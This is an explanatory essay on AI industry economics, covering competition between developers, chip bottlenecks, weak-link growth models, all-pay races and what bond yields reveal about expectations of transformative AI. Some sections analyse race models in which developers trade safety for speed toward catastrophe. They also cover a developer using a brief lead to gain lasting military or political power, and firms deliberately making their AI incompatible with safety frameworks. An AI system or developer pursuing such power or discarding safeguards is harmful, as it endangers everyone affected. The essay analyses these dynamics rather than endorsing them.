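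Anthropic's growth is the obvious objection to Graylin's argument. Its annualised revenue rose about fortyfold, to $44 billion, between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Graylin attributes much of this to a rush to deploy AI agents and a shortage of substitutes, and expects both to pass. Growth did slow sharply, to 45% in the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes partly to a few months in which Anthropic's models did poorly compared with its rivals'. This supports Graylin's view that AI customers aren't loyal, but it also suggests that many of them care which model is best, which is harder to reconcile with the analogy of buses and mopeds.

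### How a developer might escape

The convergence essay says a developer could profit from AGI if its rivals never built it, but calls this very unlikely because several companies have plenty of compute and none is far ahead. It says a monopoly lasting three to six months might also be enough to repay investors. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when the essay appeared, and the essay argues that a company could plausibly make that much in that time. The company would need an extraordinary product. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a $500 billion profit in six months would be about fifteen times its sales at that rate.

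The essay's main concern is that a brief lead could give a developer enough military or political power to protect its profits for centuries. This is a large exception, because competition lowers prices only if rivals are free to sell.

Commenters on the essay suggest that developers could instead make money by using the AI themselves before selling it. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* gives the example of financial trading, which earns trading firms about $200 billion a year. A trading advantage is worth less in total when two firms have it than when one does, so a developer might make more by trading with its AI than by renting it to traders.

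The essay replies that developers in perfect competition have no surplus to keep. This also holds for in-house trading if Birch has the same AI, because Birch would spot the same opportunities and the profits would disappear. Alder could make money this way only while it was ahead, or if it had something else that Birch lacked.

User data might be that something else. ChatGPT's conversations, for example, help OpenAI improve its chat models. The essay accepts that this data would be profitable, but compares it to the financial data Bloomberg sells to hedge funds. It says the profit would come from the data and not from AGI, though the distinction probably wouldn't matter to OpenAI's shareholders.

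### Who would pay for the next model?

If the price of AI fell to the cost of running it, nothing would be left to pay for training. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each spend $10 billion to train a model and then sell 10 billion hours of its work. Each needs to charge $2 an hour to break even, $1 for running the model and $1 for training it. But once they have spent the $10 billion they can't get it back, and either would rather sell an hour for $1.50 than lose the customer. They undercut each other until the price falls to $1, and both lose $10 billion. A company that expected this wouldn't train the next model.

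Fast followers make this harder still, because the leader pays for research that helps them undercut it. Convergence also requires several companies to keep spending heavily on self-improvement until their products are the same, and some would stop early if they expected to earn nothing at the end.

A few companies will likely survive and charge more for AI than it costs to run. *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a set of notes on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, reports that he expects three or four sellers with somewhat different products and positive margins, as in cloud computing. The notes call this a Cournot equilibrium. In the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, companies first decide how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level that sells it all.

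Suppose an hour of AI work costs $1 to supply, no buyer would pay more than $31 for it, and demand rises at a constant rate as the price falls. Cournot's model gives a price of $16 with one seller, $11 with two, $8.50 with three and $7 with four. Bertrand's model gives $1 with two or more because, unlike Cournot's, it assumes that a seller can quickly take on all of its rival's customers.

Anthropic says that customers currently want more than its compute can supply, and it links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Such limits on supply bring the market much closer to Cournot's model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. But if demand fell short of the chips developers have on order, they would have idle machines and a strong reason to cut prices. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and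 servers, while Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

Anthropic's accounts show that the market is far from selling AI at cost. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left about 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It also spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, after research and other running expenses, was 11%, which is ordinary for a software company.

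Anthropic charges far more than it costs to run its models and spends most of the difference trying to stay ahead. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that a developer that stopped training better models would soon lose its customers to rivals that caught up and undercut it. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's main plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to its competitors otherwise. If every frontier developer is in the same position, self-improvement could be necessary for survival without making any of them unusually profitable.

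Research could also continue at a loss if somebody had another reason to pay for it. Graylin thinks Chinese companies give models away partly because this brings customers to their cloud services. Some investors may not need a return either. In a reply to a commenter, the convergence essay's author agreed that early backers of AI laboratories probably saw their money more as a donation than an investment. Donations are unlikely to cover hundreds of billions of dollars of chips, though they might have covered the early models.

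The financing problem would go away if self-improvement reached a limit. Nobody would need to pay for developing a better model, so the price could fall to the running cost and stay there. The essay's prediction is therefore more plausible for a time when the research is over than while each new model is still much better than the last.

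## The case that other scarce inputs would keep power spread across many firms

Suppose Alder's AI can design a better heart drug in an afternoon than any drug company can in a year. To sell the drug, Alder still needs chips and electricity to run the AI, a laboratory to make the compound, patients willing to join a trial, a regulator's approval and doctors who trust the results. Other people control all of these. They can ask for a share of the profits, and some can refuse to deal with Alder.

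People who hold this view think power would stay spread across many firms even if one developer got far ahead or AI became almost free, because the owners of everything else needed for production would still have something to sell.

### Hanson's answer to UberTool

When Hanson asked about UberTool, he had in mind the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whom he described in his published debate with Yudkowsky. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having displaced anyone.

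Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that a trip forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. In IEEE Spectrum, he applied similar reasoning to whole economies. He argued that systems with more interacting parts should improve more smoothly, so the world economy should improve most smoothly, and it would be very surprising if one small team raced ahead of it.

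Hanson's case also rests on trade. When firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers gain too. He thought futurists tend to forget this when they picture self-sufficient space colonies. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build, but hardly anybody wants to build one. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

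Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because the feedback was too weak. Better tools didn't improve the brains of Engelbart's team, whereas a self-improving AI would upgrade the system doing the improving. He also thought full automation would change the value of working alone. Automating one step in a factory helps only a little while people do the other steps, because they still limit the factory's speed. A fully automated factory could run as fast as its machines allow.

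Hanson answered that an automated factory could still buy its parts. Each company might automate the stage it knows best and ship the results to the others. Chip production already works this way. Nvidia designs chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This is good evidence that today's developers need suppliers, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could do.

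### Who gains when AI is plentiful and chips are scarce

Suppose one company makes all the AI chips. Each chip costs $5,000 to make, and the company can't increase production this year. Two firms, Alder and Birch, have equally good AI, and either can earn $50,000 from a chip. Both want more chips than there are, so they bid the price up to about $50,000, and the chip maker gets nearly all the gain.

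AI chips are still scarce enough that chip companies, rather than AI developers, could capture some of the gains from AI. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, report that chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom, while developers' path to profit is still uncertain.

Now suppose Alder's AI improves until it can earn $100,000 from each chip, while Birch's still earns $50,000. The chip maker can always sell to Birch for $50,000. If the chip maker and Alder split the extra $50,000 evenly, Alder pays $75,000 a chip, buys all of them and keeps $25,000 on each. Birch gets no chips and closes. So scarce chips may put the weaker developer out of business rather than protect it.

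But Birch's closure is bad for the chip maker, which is left with Alder as its only customer. The two have to split everything above the chip's $5,000 cost, and the price falls to $52,500. The chip maker would do better to keep Birch in business. If Birch needed only a tenth of the chips to stay open, selling them to it at $50,000 each would cost the chip maker an average of $2,500 per chip produced, far less than the $22,500 it would lose on each chip if Birch closed.

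This works less well with several chip makers, since each would prefer that another one kept Birch going. It also fails if the chip maker owns a large stake in Alder. Gertz and Kilcrease find that chips and AI models each already come from a small number of companies. They warn that mergers between chip and model companies could concentrate them further, as could circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppliers might then keep one developer from taking all the gains, but the gains would still go to a handful of very large companies.

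Investors and cloud companies have leverage over AI developers. A developer that spends its income on its next data centre has to keep persuading people to finance the one after that. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, which had supplied much of OpenAI's money and compute, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him. Altman returned to OpenAI as chief executive within five days.

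However, suppliers also depend on AI developers. Anthropic's spending commitments for chips and servers are more than six times its annualised third-quarter sales, so its suppliers would badly want it to survive. Investors would also have less power over a developer that earned enough to build its own data centres, which might be possible if its AI had no good substitute.

### Weak links in the economy

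A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses an article in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this comparison. He attributes the steady growth to weak links in production, which are necessary tasks that hold back everything else. For example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* even though thousands of its other parts worked.

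Suppose a building firm has 50 people in the office and 50 on site, who together complete 50 houses a year, and AI takes over all the office work for free. If the office staff can retrain as builders, the firm has twice as many people on site and completes 100 houses. If they can't, it still completes 50. In either case, however good the AI becomes, the firm can't build more unless something speeds up the site work.

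Real firms have a little more freedom than this, because better designs might save some bricklaying. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure this freedom by σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, production follows a fixed recipe, as in the example. When it is 1 or more, no task is essential. Suppose the tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs become unlimited and the supply of all other tasks stays the same. If σ is between 0 and 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

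| What AI makes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. The results depend heavily on σ, though, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

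The model also implies that as a task becomes unlimited, its share of total income falls to zero. The income would go to whoever supplies the tasks that are still scarce, such as electricians and landowners, rather than to AI developers.

That result assumes that AI sellers compete. Suppose instead that Alder has the only AI that can do cognitive work, and that the economy produces $100 without it and $119 with it. If everyone else bargained together, they would pay Alder no more than $19, because they could produce $100 without the AI. Alder would get at most 16% of the economy, an enormous amount for one company, but at least 84% would go to others. With σ at 0.75, Alder's share could reach 70%. Alder might also get more by making customers compete for the AI, since a builder without it would lose business to one that had it.

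So weak links don't rule out a dominant company, and they don't protect firms whose work AI makes free. Alder could put every accountancy firm in the country out of business without changing total output much.

### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks every year, including research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. But if people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

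In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that large gains won't come until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026) thinks this idea explains most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of people in AI (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*). Some critics accept the model but expect faster automation. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

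The dates in the simulations are less certain than the reasoning about weak links. To estimate how quickly past automation happened, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Even in their faster version, machines gain on people by only 9.5 percentage points a year at each task. AI has recently improved much faster than that at programming and mathematics, but not at wiring a house.

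### Why firms stop growing

Alder could try to buy the scarce inputs, starting with the building firm, then a quarry, a hospital and a railway, until it owned most of the economy. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, recalls that Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected capitalism to end in a similar way, with a few giant firms running everything.

The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why firms usually stop well short of that. Buying something from another company means finding a supplier, agreeing a price and writing a contract. Doing the work inside the firm avoids those steps but requires managers, who make more mistakes as the firm grows. If a legal job costs $100 either way, plus $10 to negotiate with an outside lawyer or $15 to manage an in-house one, the firm will hire the outside lawyer. A firm keeps growing only while managing one more task costs less than arranging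 to buy it.

AI could make management cheaper. On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker said that a large project is hard to divide among people who have only a faint idea of how their part fits in. Another replied that ever-larger neural networks could ease this problem much faster than past inventions have. But AI can also find suppliers and draft contracts, which would make outsiders cheaper to hire. If it cut the management cost from $15 to $3 and the haggling cost from $10 to $1, the firm would still hire the outsider.

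Friedrich Hayek gave another reason in 1945, when he argued against economists who thought a central planner could run an economy. Much of the knowledge a planner would need is local and short-lived. A haulier knows which lorry is coming back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what a regular customer will buy. Hayek thought no one could collect all this in one place while it was still useful, so the people who had the knowledge should make the decisions. A giant company has the same difficulty collecting this knowledge as a central planner does.

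### How AI could favour central ownership

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken both of the reasons headquarters can't run everything, by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process far more of that data.

In one model of a business such as a chain of cafés, either the local managers or headquarters can own the shops. A manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still use that knowledge if she falls out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all. In the model, local ownership works better as long as only the manager can know the neighbourhood. If AI can learn the same things from sales records, ownership by headquarters becomes more attractive.

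Headquarters also has to be able to use what it learns. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

*N* is the number of cafés, and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. The multiplier λ measures how much coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that she could get on her own. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to raise the return sixfold to meet the condition if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination has to raise it only 1.2-fold.

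Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and give out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales that went to businesses with a single shop fell from about half to a third. Computers may have helped big firms replace small ones, but large chains still compete with one another.

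The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the effect could go the other way. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters has knowledge the café manager lacks, for instance about marketing and supply chains. With AI to forecast demand and manage her stock, she might not need the café chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it at developing new product ideas.

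Goldfarb's argument depends on the manager having access to good AI, which he expects competition between developers to provide. If Alder alone had the best AI and used it only in its own businesses, its headquarters would become much better at running cafés while independent managers stayed as they were. The limits to firm size therefore protect much less against a leader that has already beaten its AI rivals.

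Some limits would remain even then. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, at least for a while, and laws may require a human doctor or pilot. But they think these cases would make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI kept improving.

### Building around the bottlenecks, or buying them

The main objection to this whole case is that a sufficiently capable AI could design substitutes for today's scarce inputs, or earn enough money to buy the companies that own them.

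Software is the quickest substitute for more chips. If Alder finds a way to do the same work with half the chips, it can immediately use the improvement on every chip it has. A better chip design helps only with chips not yet made, and new factories take much longer to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. To do the same within a six-month lead, Alder would have to work about nine times as fast. AI could speed up the planning, but building the factory and installing and testing the machines take much of the time.

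Buying existing factories is faster than building new ones, but it requires owners who will sell. Suppose Alder needs only a factory to start a business that would earn $10 billion a year, and a suitable one is worth $1 billion to its present owner. The owner can ask for far more than $1 billion, with the limit set by Alder's alternatives. If Alder could build its own factory for $5 billion in two years, it would lose $20 billion of earnings while it waited, so it would pay up to $25 billion for the existing one. If AI cut the construction cost to $2 billion and the time to six months, Alder would pay no more than $7 billion.

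So AI could weaken a supplier's position before Alder had built anything, because a believable threat to build a substitute would be enough to lower the price. But Alder would need such a threat against many suppliers at once, and it couldn't afford to buy them all. It could pay for the most important ones with its own shares, though their owners would then share in its profits. A government could also block the purchases.

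Some bottlenecks can't be removed at any price. Alder can't build a second regulator, and engineering can't produce ten years of safety records for a drug that patients started taking last month. But Alder could start with businesses that need neither, such as software or financial trading, and enter medicine later.

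## How prices, profits and investment work when a technology could be worth almost anything

People who expect one AI developer to buy its way past every obstacle often assume that its product would have almost unlimited value. In May 2019, before OpenAI had sold a product, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told TechCrunch that with AGI the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. Altman justified capping investors' profits by saying that one group of investors shouldn't have all of that value.

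A technology can be worth an enormous amount to the world without earning its maker much. Even if it did earn a fortune, the companies competing for that money might together spend just as much trying to win it.

### Why value isn't revenue

People die within days if they have no water, so the first litre each day is worth nearly everything they own. Yet tap water in most rich countries costs a fraction of a cent per litre. Adam Smith discussed this puzzle in 1776, comparing water with diamonds. The usual answer is that the price reflects the value of one more litre, and people who already have enough to drink use that litre to wash the car. A company that owned all the water could charge far more, which is one reason governments regulate water companies.

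Buyers also can't pay more than they own or can borrow, even for something they value above any sum of money, such as a cure for their child's cancer. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year. If AI doubled that, its users together would pay at most the extra $120 trillion a year. A developer could collect the full amount only if it had no competitors and knew exactly how much each customer was willing to pay.

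Gains in the distant future are worth little to an investor today. At an interest rate of 5%, $1 sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) received in a thousand years is worth about 65 cents now. So the possibility that people might one day settle other galaxies hardly affects what a share is worth, however much it matters morally.

When a company's estimated value approaches infinity, it is usually because somebody has assumed rapid growth forever. If profits grow at a steady rate *g* and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth next year's profit divided by *r* − *g*. Suppose next year's profit is $10 billion and *r* is 8%. The company is worth $125 billion with no growth, $500 billion with 6% growth and $10 trillion with 7.9% growth. At 8% the formula gives infinity. But a company can't outgrow the economy forever, because it would end up larger than the economy. And if the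 whole economy grew faster, interest rates would probably rise, which would raise *r*.

### One seller or two

Suppose customers would gain $10 trillion a year if they could buy AI for what it costs to run. As in the earlier Cournot example, demand rises at a constant rate as the price falls.

| Market | Each seller's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, charging everyone the same price | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
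| Two sellers, competing on quantity (Cournot) | $2.2 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Two identical sellers with chips to spare, competing on price (Bertrand) | $0 | $10 trillion |

In the first two markets, part of the $10 trillion goes to nobody, because the high price keeps out customers who would have paid more than the AI costs to run.

If AI became ten times as valuable, a single seller would make $50 trillion, while the two sellers that compete on price would still make nothing. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create suggests that markets usually end up close to the bottom row. So AI developers may not get rich even if AI's total value is very large. A larger total mostly increases how much money depends on whether there is one seller or several.

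### What developers would spend to win

The prospect of being the only seller affects how much developers spend. Economists can study the race to become that seller as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. Similarly, an AI developer that loses the race doesn't get its training costs back.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, compete for a monopoly worth $1 trillion, and whichever spends more on research gets it. If Alder knew Birch would spend $400 billion, it would spend slightly more. Birch would then want to spend more than that, and so on up to $1 trillion, where the winner makes no profit and each company would rather have spent nothing. But if Birch spent nothing, Alder could win with one dollar. So neither company can settle on a budget that the other could predict.

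In equilibrium, each company picks its budget at random, with every sum from zero to $1 trillion equally likely. If Birch does this, a budget of $300 billion gives Alder a 30% chance of winning. That chance is worth $300 billion on average, which is what it costs. The same is true of every other budget in the range. Each company spends $500 billion on average, so their combined spending equals the prize on average and neither expects a profit. Half the time, their combined spending exceeds the prize. Real companies don't choose their budgets at random, but they do keep their plans partly secret, which has a similar effect.

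Adding bidders doesn't change total spending. Four identical companies would spend an average of $250 billion each, or $1 trillion in total. A $10 trillion prize would attract $10 trillion of spending, so a bigger prize doesn't by itself make AI a better investment. Chip makers and power companies would receive much of the money whoever won.

Alder can expect a profit if its research is more efficient. Suppose each dollar it spends achieves as much as two of Birch's. Birch would never spend more than $1 trillion, and Alder can match that with $500 billion. In equilibrium, Birch stays out of the race half the time, and the two companies together spend an average of $500 billion. Alder's expected profit is $500 billion.

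The all-pay auction exaggerates how much companies would spend, because a company that spends even slightly more than its rival is certain to win. In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, a company that does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning. Two identical companies then spend half the prize between them, and four spend three-quarters. The loser may also have something to sell, which reduces the gain from winning. If second place in the all-pay auction were worth $900 billion, Alder and Birch would be competing for only the extra $100 billion and would spend that much in total.

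### Racing for something with negative expected value

The first AGI might also cause a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but its AGI is more likely to cause what the paper calls doom. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

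In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

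A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. Doom costs every firm $200 billion, whoever causes it. The chance of doom is 25% with two firms and rises by five percentage points with each additional firm.

| Firms in the race | Chance of doom | Expected payoff to the winner | Expected payoff to each loser |
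|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | +$25 billion | −$50 billion |
| 3 | 30% | +$10 billion | −$60 billion |
| 4 | 35% | −$5 billion | −$70 billion |

With four firms, all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays in the race has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects to lose about $54 billion. If it dropped out, the chance of doom would fall to 30%, but it would expect to lose $60 billion, so it stays.

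A worse catastrophe wouldn't make winning less attractive compared with losing. If the catastrophe cost each firm $400 billion, the winner's and losers' payoffs would both fall by $70 billion, and winning would still be $65 billion better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same thing in a model of when firms deploy AGI. The catastrophe lowers every firm's payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't deter any of them. But this assumes that a firm can't make the catastrophe less likely by leaving. In the four-firm example it can, and at a cost of $400 billion, a firm would do slightly better to quit.

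Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dziuda says that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because developers can work on safety as well as speed. Restricting compute in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe.

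The model's main weakness in predicting real behaviour is its assumption that being first is enormously valuable. If several firms reached AGI within months of one another and competed on price, being first would be worth much less. The model's assumption of a fixed pool of resources is also doubtful, since a new AI developer usually brings new investors with it.

Firms might instead watch one another and stop in time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing AI. A firm that stops can still sell the technology it has, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and has a 1% chance of destroying the industry, the firm carries on. Once the monthly risk is above 3%, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

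If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by that point at the latest. But if each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster occurs. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

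### Investing in a company that might make money worthless

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller considered a company that could earn trillions by creating AGI but might also make money worthless, for example if the AI exterminated humanity or if whoever controlled it ignored existing property rights. Miller argued that the company's share price would reflect only the outcomes in which money still mattered.

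Suppose Alder can choose between two designs for its AI.

| Outcome | Fast design | Careful design |
|---|---|---|
| Alder makes $1 trillion | 30% | 29% |
| The product fails and the shares become worthless | 60% | 71% |
| All money becomes worthless | 10% | 0% |

The careful design removes a 10% chance of catastrophe and reduces the chance of success by only one percentage point. But the fast design is the better investment, because the shares pay nothing if the product fails or if money becomes worthless. Its advantage is larger when an investor is choosing between Alder's shares and a bond, which would also be worthless after the catastrophe. The investor can then ignore that 10%, and in the remaining 90% of cases the fast design succeeds a third of the time. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. The relative price of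 two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on outcomes in which the payouts are still worth something.

Shareholders don't want to die, but a small investor who refuses to buy the shares has almost no influence on which design Alder chooses, and so has little reason to give up the return. For the same reason, share prices would not reflect the value of a utopia without money. Miller thought these incentives might even lead a company to deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for keeping AGI friendly to people. The company would be more likely to adopt such a framework if doing so also made the product less likely to fail.

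In a reply published with Miller's chapter, Hanson accepted the logic but thought it extreme to assume that one company would remake the world overnight. He also expected a private company, rather than a publicly traded one, to attempt such a project. About 83% of private companies are managed by a controlling shareholder, and Hanson thought such a person would probably consider what would happen if money lost its value. Unlike a small investor, a controlling shareholder can choose the careful design, but they would also have the most to gain from the fast one.

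heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI advised investors on its website to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also cautioned that investors could lose all their money, that the company might never make a profit and that its mission came first.

Investors still bought into OpenAI despite the warning. SoftBank led a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* These investors didn't necessarily dismiss the warning. Even someone who took it completely seriously might buy, because if money stopped mattering, the cash they had kept would be worthless too.

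### What interest rates should show

If investors expected transformative AI soon, that expectation should affect prices well outside the AI industry. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best place to look for this effect is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save and a good reason to borrow. So does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. If many people think in either of these ways, there will be more borrowers and fewer lenders, and interest rates will rise. In a simple model, the real interest rate is approximately

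*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ.

Here ρ measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The multiplier θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points.

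Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89, and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. In the original 2023 version of their argument, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates.

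Technology companies' spending suggests more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from this spending and industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain. But companies in an all-pay race would spend heavily even if AI added little to the economy, as long as the winner could take over a large existing market.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. The company with $10 billion of profit next year, a required return of 8% and growth of 6% is worth $500 billion. If AI raises both its growth rate and the required return by one percentage point, its value doesn't change. If growth rises by one point but the required return rises by two, its value falls to $333 billion, even though its profits will grow faster.

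People might also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, describes investors who think a singularity might reduce their own consumption. These investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance, because the shares would do well just when the investors most needed the money. High prices for AI shares could therefore partly reflect pessimism.

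Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the interest-rate argument by pointing out that different kinds of growth affect saving differently. If growth means more of what people already buy, extra money will be less useful in the future. But if AI is going to produce a treatment for ageing, people may want to save up for it. It is also unclear whether people who expect extinction would borrow and spend. They might plan for survival, since their savings would matter only in that case.

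### What happened to bonds when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested the argument using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a release made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, government bond yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their predicted date for AGI earlier.

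In the simplest model, this means that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Investors would have to believe that better AI made people poorer, or that it made both extinction and abundance less likely. The combined effect is also surprisingly large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from an earlier version of the study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points in total, when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

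Some of the falls may have been chance. Andrews and Farboodi's most reliable results cover the 15 trading days before and after each release. If releases had no effect, movements this large would still occur about 4% of the time by one test and 8% by another, after correcting for the number of bonds they studied. Over 30 trading days on either side, the figures are 13% and 15%.

Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, of which 23 were open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Across all 47, there was almost no effect. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that coincided with earlier AGI forecasts and those that coincided with later ones. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit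 from it. Or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news by chance.

### Why good news about AI might lower interest rates

Yields can fall even when investors expect AI to succeed. In a model from a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this could happen. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on safe bonds expect to have less to spend, so they want to save more, which pushes the interest rate down.

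An earlier model, in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. It assumes that each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth in advance, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. So the effect on interest rates depends on who gets the gains from AI and how, as well as on the size of the gains.

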